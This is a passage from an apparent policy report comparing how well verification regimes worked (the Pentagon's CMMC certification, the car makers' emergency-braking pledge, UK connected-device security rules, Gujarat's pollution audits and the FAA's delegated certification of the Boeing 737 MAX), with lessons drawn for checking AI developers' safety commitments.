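During the rulemaking, contractors asked the department to state that it would reimburse the cost of reassessment and recertification, and it declined. It had answered the broader complaints by simplifying the programme and spreading it over several years. The department maintained that CMMC added no new security requirements and only made contractors prove that they met the existing ones. That is correct, but having to prove compliance was the expensive part for firms that had never complied.

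Universities also do defence research, and they wanted different changes. EDUCAUSE, the higher-education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Such help would be useful to a firm that doesn't know how to comply, but not to one that knows its score is false.

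### The department changes its mind

On 13 July 2026, four months before outside certificates were due to become a general requirement, the department suspended the change. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "the math just simply doesn't math" for small and medium-sized firms. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, Davies cited costs of more than $7 billion a year and said that over 100,000 companies needed assessments from only about 100 assessors. The figure of 100 seems to count assessment organisations rather than individual assessors, but there was a shortage either way.

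The department also told its officials to remove the requirements for outside and government certification from solicitations and existing contracts, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) explained. Contractors still have to assess themselves and protect the data. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) promises "select government-led assessments" in the meantime but does not specify how many.

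A task force then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said over half favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is weak evidence about whether the programme was a good idea, because contractors would have had to pay for the certificates, while the people a stolen weapon design might endanger are unlikely to have written in.

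Davies also argued that a firm can comply without being secure, because an assessment shows how it protects its data on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. CMMC also concentrated on data and neglected the machinery factories depend on. These are good criticisms of the certificate, but they aren't reasons to prefer self-assessment. It also produces a score for a single day, and MORSECORP's went uncorrected for more than two years.

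The Cyber AB told the task force that the department had already tried self-assessment and that it had failed. The organisation has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but MORSECORP's score and the inspector general's finding of violations in ten cases out of ten support its claim. Davies acknowledged that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors were following the rules.

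Some contractors are continuing anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, a security company, in which most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Firms that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. In August, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* that two other industry surveys had found contractors' confidence in their compliance outpacing their evidence for it, which is the problem outside assessment was supposed to solve.

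The department has not ruled out cancelling CMMC. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Why one took a year and the other stalled

The most obvious difference is what the checkers had to examine. A laboratory can test one refrigerator and learn something about every other unit of that model. Contractors each have their own computers, staff and habits, so an assessor who has examined one knows almost nothing about the next. Most energy tests also produce a figure that either meets the limit or doesn't, while a security assessment requires many separate judgments.

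The consequences of failure may matter just as much. A refrigerator can legally be sold without an Energy Star label, but a contractor can't win the contract without the required certificate, and losing it might force a small defence supplier to close. Contractors therefore had much more reason than appliance makers to fight certification, and they could complain to members of Congress.

The EPA was also in a stronger position than the Defense Department. It could change the terms for using its label, and if some manufacturers left, shoppers would still have plenty of refrigerators to choose from. The Defense Department needs its suppliers, so refusing to deal with uncertified firms in November 2026 might have forced it to delay its own programmes or grant many waivers. A buyer can force its suppliers to meet a standard only if it can do without some of them, so a government that comes to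 depend on two or three AI developers would have the same difficulty.

A cheaper scheme might have avoided part of this problem. The department could let contractors assess themselves, then send outside assessors to a random tenth of them each year. (Energy Star's certifiers retest about that share of models, though only after checking every model once.) This would take about 8,000 assessments a year instead of 26,700. By the deterrence formula, the penalty for a false score would have to exceed ten times what a firm saved by cheating, so the scheme would work poorly against small firms that couldn't pay it. But the department would at least learn how far the reported scores were from the truth, which it can't learn from a sample of ten contractors.

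AI developers have made promises of both kinds. Testing whether a particular model will help someone build a weapon is like testing a refrigerator, provided the developer releases the same model the laboratory tested. The promise to protect model weights is much closer to NIST SP 800-171, as are certificates for AI management systems.

A standard for protecting model weights could copy the defence scoring system, with larger deductions for more dangerous gaps. The queue for assessment would be much shorter because the accord has only six signatories, and a few dozen assessors might be enough. But the assessors would need to be unusually skilled, and developers would have to trust them with details of how their models could be stolen.

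## A promise kept and a code ignored: emergency braking in cars and security in connected devices

Self-declaration failed among defence contractors, but it can work. In March 2016, 20 car makers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars in the United States, and all of them did. They reported their own figures and would have faced no fine for missing the deadline. In 2018 the UK government asked makers of internet-connected household products to follow a voluntary code. Five years later, most makers worldwide were still ignoring one of its cheapest requirements.

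### What the car makers promised

An automatic emergency braking system uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does too little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, negotiated the pledge together with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. According to IIHS (2016), the signatories accounted for more than 99% of the US market, so hardly any carmaker could undercut them by staying out.

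The pledge was much more specific than most AI promises. By the production year starting on 1 September 2022, emergency braking had to be standard on at least 95% of cars and trucks rated at up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, run at 12 mph and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. The warning also had to come early enough to meet some of NHTSA's existing rating criteria.

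Each carmaker attested that its own systems qualified. But IIHS ran the same track tests for its safety ratings, and anyone could look up which models had emergency braking. The carmakers' letters and yearly reports went into a public file, and Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products for shoppers, helped monitor progress.

### The yearly count

By August 2019 four makers had reached the target, while Fiat Chrysler, General Motors, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were equipping fewer than a third of their vehicles with automatic emergency braking. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), David Friedman of Consumer Reports accused the four lagging makers by name of letting their customers down, and warned that further delay would "signal the need for mandatory standards". The pledge set no interim targets, so none of them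 had broken it.

A year later, five makers still had automatic emergency braking on fewer than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Jaguar Land Rover was counted as zero, even though Consumer Reports found automatic brakes on all its 2021 models, because the company had not reported that the brakes met the pledge's performance requirements. It could have claimed full compliance under a pledge with less specific requirements.

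The table gives the percentage of each maker's light vehicles that had qualifying brakes, in production years ending on 31 August.

| Maker | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Audi | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
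| Nissan | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Mazda | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Maserati | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| General Motors | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyundai | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Kia | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
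| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Porsche | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Ford | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Mitsubishi | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| **Makers that had reached the target** | **2** | **4** | **10** | **12** | **15** | **20** |

Makers could stop reporting once they passed 95%, so some of the later figures repeat an earlier year's. Honda's figure fell in 2022 because of supply problems. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that four makers jumped from about three-quarters or less to at least 96% in the final year, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

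In 2016 the makers had also promised to put emergency braking on virtually all trucks rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. IIHS later described this target as 95% of a maker's combined production of light and heavy vehicles. General Motors had already met the target by that measure in 2023, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had emergency braking.

### How much the pledge achieved

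NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than a formal rule, which it thought it could not realistically bring in before 2025. IIHS expected those three years to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. It later raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025, based on research in which systems with both a warning and automatic braking halved rear-end crashes.

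These forecasts compare the pledge with a slower rule. Nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened without either, because almost the whole industry signed and left no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for chemical plants. Some makers would surely have fitted the brakes anyway, because safety features sell cars, and Toyota had reached 90% by 2018.

Still, the pledge seems to have done more than consumer ratings do alone. The preamble to NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, notes that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, when the government promoted it only through safety ratings. By contrast, about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic emergency braking.

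The threat of law may have helped. In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a braking rule. Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line* counted 12 automakers that had reached the target by that August, so the order can't explain their progress, though it may have hurried the other eight.

### What the pledge left out

A car could pass the pledge's test by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the car in front. That slowdown is useful, since the car would hit with only 36% of its original kinetic energy. But according to NHTSA, the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage come from crashes at more than 25 mph. In 2019, only 16 of the 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck hit another vehicle happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less.

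The 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), demands far more:

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle ahead** | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| **Pedestrians** | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests by day and in the dark |
| **Top speed at which the system must brake** | No requirement beyond the tests | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
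| **Vehicles covered** | At least 95% of those up to 8,500 pounds, with heavier ones later | All those up to 10,000 pounds |
| **Deadline** | Production year starting September 2022 | September 2029 for most makers |

Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, so its buyer has less reason to pay for their safety. For a similar reason, NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian braking as fast as they had spread braking for other cars. Many makers did add pedestrian detection without having promised it, partly because IIHS, the insurers' institute, required it for its safety awards. But most of these systems worked badly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) announced a night-time test for the next year's awards. IIHS could keep raising its standard without anyone's consent,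 while the pledge's standard stayed at the level the makers had agreed to.

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It estimated the cost, mostly for software, at $354 million a year, or about $24 per vehicle if makers sell 15 million a year.

### The industry goes to court

Car makers had kept a promise that most of them could meet with existing technology, but they fought the stricter rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) recount the dispute in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. That November the regulator made only small changes to the rule, a decision the group's president called "disastrous". On 17 January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, which it described as "practically impossible with available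 technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new Trump administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date stands for now. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

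The technical dispute is hard to settle from outside. In 2024 NHTSA reported that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided both the vehicle ahead and a pedestrian dummy in its tests. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* cited this as proof that the rule was feasible. But a rule for every new car requires even the weakest models to pass reliably, so the newer results don't contradict the older ones. Still, it seems odd that a regulator would find the technology less ready in 2026 than in 2024, and the change of administration probably explains some of that.

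### The UK's code for connected devices

A connected device is a product that uses the internet, such as a doorbell camera, a baby monitor or a smart oven. Buyers can't easily tell whether one is secure. A hacker can also use a hijacked camera to attack strangers' websites while the camera keeps working normally for its owner, who then has little reason to complain.

In October 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of connected devices. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The standard was also voluntary, but governments elsewhere began to base their own rules on it.

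The UK then set legal requirements on three of the code's topics through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose product rules came into force in April 2024. Makers may no longer ship devices with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must publish a way to report security flaws and say when people who report them can expect a reply. They must also state how long they will provide security updates, although the law doesn't set a minimum period.

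Each product needs a statement of compliance, but no outsider has to test the product first. Instead, the regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can have products taken off the market.

The argument for self-declaration is mainly that it avoids cost and delay. Hundreds of makers sell cheap devices and change them often, so compulsory certification would add a fee and a wait for each new model. It would also add little for two of the three requirements, because anyone can check whether a maker has published a reporting page and an update period. Self-declaration would work less well for the code's more technical guidelines, such as those on storing data securely, and the UK left these voluntary.

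### What makers did before and after the law

Copper Horse, a security consultancy, has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular connected devices publish a way to report flaws. The latest results are in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), a report for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body ("IoT" stands for "internet of things").

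| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Makers with a way to report flaws (%)** | 9.7 | 13.3 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 27.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 40.5 |

In the five years before the law, the share rose by about three percentage points a year. It then rose by almost 12 points in 2024 and five in 2025. The survey added many new makers in 2023, which explains that year's fall and makes the earlier trend look slower than it was. Even so, the timing suggests the law had an effect, and some of the new policies refer to it.

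The survey covers makers worldwide, and the law doesn't reach all of them because some may not sell in Britain. New companies also keep arriving. Only 16 of the 68 makers added in 2025 (24%) had a reporting policy, compared with 43% of the rest. Panesar and colleagues project that at the current rate every maker will have one by about 2040, though they expect the EU's new Cyber Resilience Act to speed this up before it applies in full in December 2027.

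Makers whose products are sold in large shops do better. The UK law also puts duties on importers and retailers, and in 2025 every popular maker sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy. Across six UK retailers, 86% of makers had one, up from 73% in 2024. On Amazon's UK site, only 60% did, more than a year after the law took effect.

However, the figure for three big American retailers rose even more, from 45% to 78%, although the US had no comparable law. Part of this rise is probably because the researchers counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but only the 15 most popular in 2025, and popular makers tend to do better. British law may also have helped American shoppers, since an online reporting page is open to everyone.

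A published policy is weak evidence of security. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, passed the survey's stricter test by publishing both a policy and a timetable for replies. But it answered only 11% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the company that hosts its reporting system. Qardio, which makes heart monitors, also passed, although it had apparently stopped shipping products the year before. Apple and Amazon failed the stricter test because they gave no timetable.

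### Why the outcomes differed

Cost can't explain why device makers lagged behind car makers, because a page for reporting security flaws costs very little, while car makers had to fit sensors and brakes. A lack of publicity doesn't explain it either, because the Copper Horse survey names the device makers that fail, just as IIHS named the car makers that lagged.

Publicity works best on companies with a reputation to lose. The braking pledge involved 20 firms, nearly all of them famous, and each had signed a letter. The device survey covers 491 makers, most of which had promised nothing. On Walmart's website the researchers found a GPS tracker with no brand name and another device whose brand appeared to sell trousers, and people can't shame a company they can't identify. *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?*, a separate Consumer Reports survey of 75 makers of popular devices, found that only 28% lacked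 an easy-to-find way to report flaws, a much better result than Copper Horse's.

Customers also influence whether makers adopt a reporting policy. Of the 48 makers of connected devices for businesses that Copper Horse follows, 44 had one. Households rarely ask about security when they choose a device, but business buyers are more likely to ask and can refuse to buy without it.

Car buyers do ask about crashes, and insurers helped them. Insurers pay when cars collide, so they benefit from accurate, strict ratings. In 2016 they told car makers that they might offer discounts for automatic emergency braking once they had enough data. Connected devices had no similar backing from insurers, and a hacked baby monitor rarely leads to an insurance claim. Car makers also had reason to expect a rule if they failed to keep their promise, because the regulator was tracking their progress and already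 had the power to write one.

### Which of these conditions AI developers share

Of these cases, the braking pledge is the strongest evidence that voluntary action can change a whole industry. Some of the conditions behind it also hold among frontier developers, which are few, well known and sensitive to bad publicity. But the signatories of the 2026 accord cover much less of their market than the car makers did, because Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer are outside the accord.

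Car makers promised to install emergency braking, which some cars on sale already had and which IIHS crash data had shown to work. AI developers have no equivalent part that makes a model safe, but they do have some well-understood precautions, such as giving outside testers access before release or restricting which staff can copy a model's weights. A pledge to take these precautions could be as specific as the car makers' pledge.

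Outsiders could count how often developers give testers access. But for a yearly table on who can copy the weights, they would have to rely on developers' own reports, with no equivalent of the IIHS test track to catch mistakes.

A car maker could add emergency braking at a model's next redesign without delaying its release, and could advertise the feature, whereas outside testing can delay an AI developer's release.

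AI mostly lacks insurers' ratings and the threat of a federal rule. Because there is so little insurance for AI catastrophes, no group of companies both loses money when models are unsafe and can pay for independent ratings to prevent those losses.

Public counting would be the easiest condition to meet. Each year, a body that takes no money from developers could publish the share of each company's major models that were tested by outsiders before release, using a fixed definition of testing. It could start without anyone's permission, and a developer that scored 20% while its rivals scored 90% would face pressure to explain the gap. But if the developers negotiated the definition themselves, they would probably choose one that most of them could already meet, as the car makers did with a test at 25 mph.

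## When the checker depends on the firm: pollution audits in Gujarat and the Boeing 737 MAX

Car makers kept their braking pledge even though no outsider had to approve their figures. Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, have needed outside audits since 1996, but auditors made up many of the results. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and two years later two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

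Compulsory checks failed in both cases partly because the checkers depended on the firms they were checking. Gujarat's factories chose and paid their own auditors, and Boeing employees did much of the FAA's checking. Gujarat offers better evidence about remedies because its regulator let four economists test some of them in a randomised experiment.

### A market for favourable reports

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a pollution audit system whose rules looked strict. The High Court of Gujarat created it because state inspections weren't keeping pollution within legal limits. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and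 sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed members with degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and could close a plant that filed no report.

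Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant and having a laboratory analyse them cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. But plants paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. The board knew that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never followed them up, but they lost.

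### The experiment

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new ones for 2009 and 2010. The new rules made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
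- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

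The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

The re-checks did not show the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit, as they would have if factories had been spending just enough on filters to comply. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors had apparently been writing down a safe number without measuring anything, so very clean factories got no credit for it.

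The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison, using figures from the last season of the experiment.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the limit, according to the auditor** | 85% | 67% |
| **Within the limit, according to the re-check** | 56% | 62% |
| **Gap between them** | 29 points | 5 points |
| **Just below the limit, according to the auditor** | 37% | 18% |
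| **Just below the limit, according to the re-check** | 10% | 9% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. They didn't end them, as the remaining cluster just below the limit shows.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This suggests that the new rules changed how the same firms reported, and that the experiment didn't succeed just by recruiting more honest auditors. That is encouraging for any industry with few qualified auditors, as AI has now.

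### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, which uses up the oxygen that fish need, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the legal limit was 30.

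Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They preferred the uncapped estimate because those plants had long records of violations, so the readings were probably real.

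The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants because the board reserved its harshest penalties mostly for them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. In the deterrence formula, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a large penalty F.

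The researchers estimate the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the rules, because the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't settle this, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package of changes. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have gotten useful results from testing each part separately.

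They did find some weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but not at the other plants. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after one of their other clients in that group was re-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

There is also a good argument that the parts need one another. If auditors earn more but nobody re-checks their work, they can pocket the extra money. If re-checks exist but plants still choose their auditors, lenient auditors still win customers. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they can't afford to take the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't cite this experiment as evidence that the part would work alone.

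### More inspections

The same four researchers also tested whether the board could replace the auditors by sending its own inspectors more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the paper by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. The board doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, which it chose at random.

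Those plants increased their compliance only slightly. A working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reported that they were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits, but that the effect on more consequential outcomes was weaker. The most likely reason is poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the board had poor information about which plants were polluting.

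Random checks worked on the auditors but not on the plants, probably because inaccurate auditors lost money or future work, while plants slightly over the limit lost little. The cheaper scheme suggested earlier for defence contractors relies only on random visits, so the department should probably reserve some visits for the firms it suspects most.

### Employees who act for the regulator

American aviation has a much stronger regulator than Gujarat's factories do, but the FAA can't examine every part of a new airliner itself. The law lets it delegate the work to qualified people outside the agency, as it has done for more than 50 years. Since 2005 it has also been able to delegate to a whole company through the Organization Designation Authorization programme, in which a unit of the company's employees tests designs and approves them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid the employees in its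 unit, whom it called authorised representatives when it was developing the 737 MAX. In standards terms, they were first-party assessors with a regulator's powers.

The FAA was supposed to delegate certification of only low-risk, well-understood designs and handle anything new or critical to safety itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA issued the certificate, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%).

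There is a good case for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than a visiting official could, and their advantage grows as aircraft become more complex. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason and because they have limited staff. The safety record is also very good. In the United States, deaths per 100 million airline passengers fell by 95% in about 20 years, and American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

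That record makes it hard to argue that delegation inevitably leads to disaster. It doesn't prove that delegation makes flying safer, because many other things improved over the same period and no similar aircraft were certified without delegation for comparison. The same arguments about expertise apply to AI, where few people outside the leading developers know how to examine their largest models.

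### How Boeing handled MCAS

Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the new one without flight simulator training, which would have taken airlines time and money. The project's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding this training was a "design objective".

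In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so that requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this one customer.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the plane met the air, although the plane had two. A single faulty sensor could therefore set it off. The committee found a series of warnings and decisions:

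- **November 2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- **June 2013.** Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed.
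- **2015.** An authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- **March 2016.** Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's tail more forcefully at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. (The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)
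- **June 2016.** After a test flight, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS coming on repeatedly. Colleagues discounted them.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The plane crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. Boeing's design was at fault, but so was Lion Air's reporting. The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight had regained control by cutting power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, but their captain didn't record this in the maintenance log for the next crew.

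### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

The defenders of delegation were right about expertise. Boeing's authorised representatives asked the right questions about MCAS years before the crashes, and an FAA engineer who knew the plane less well might never have thought of them. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules didn't always require them to.

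Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision. The 39% figure could also be too low, because people afraid to report pressure may be afraid to mention it in their employer's survey.

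The FAA commissioned its own review from a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, and concluded that the FAA's "limited involvement" had left it unable to assess Boeing's work on MCAS properly, as AIN (2019) reported. The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the plane, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), suggests looking for ways to make the delegation programme less bureaucratic, so that important information reaches the FAA more easily. It takes no position on whether delegation is desirable in general.

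The Joint Authorities Technical Review also identified a problem that independent checkers alone wouldn't solve. When a manufacturer modifies an approved plane, the rules focus on the parts that change and those that the change affects. The review found that the FAA had followed this process for the 737 MAX's flight controls, but that the process didn't adequately cover the combined effects of many small changes or how pilots would cope with them. An aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. AI developers also update approved models constantly, and a certifier who examined only each update could miss the combined effects.

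Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so the report's harsher judgments of motive deserve some caution. But it relies heavily on Boeing's e-mails and records, and the international panel reached similar conclusions about undue pressure and the FAA's poor grasp of MCAS.

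The FAA had its own problems with independence. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a February 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The FAA's penalties were also small compared with Boeing's gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion in 2018. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases and investigations, some of which concerned delegated employees who had represented Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's.

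### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new employee a manufacturer proposes for delegated work, and the law forbids managers to interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

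These rules deal directly with what happened to MCAS, but the manufacturer still pays the people who check its work. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference harder. The panel thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions.

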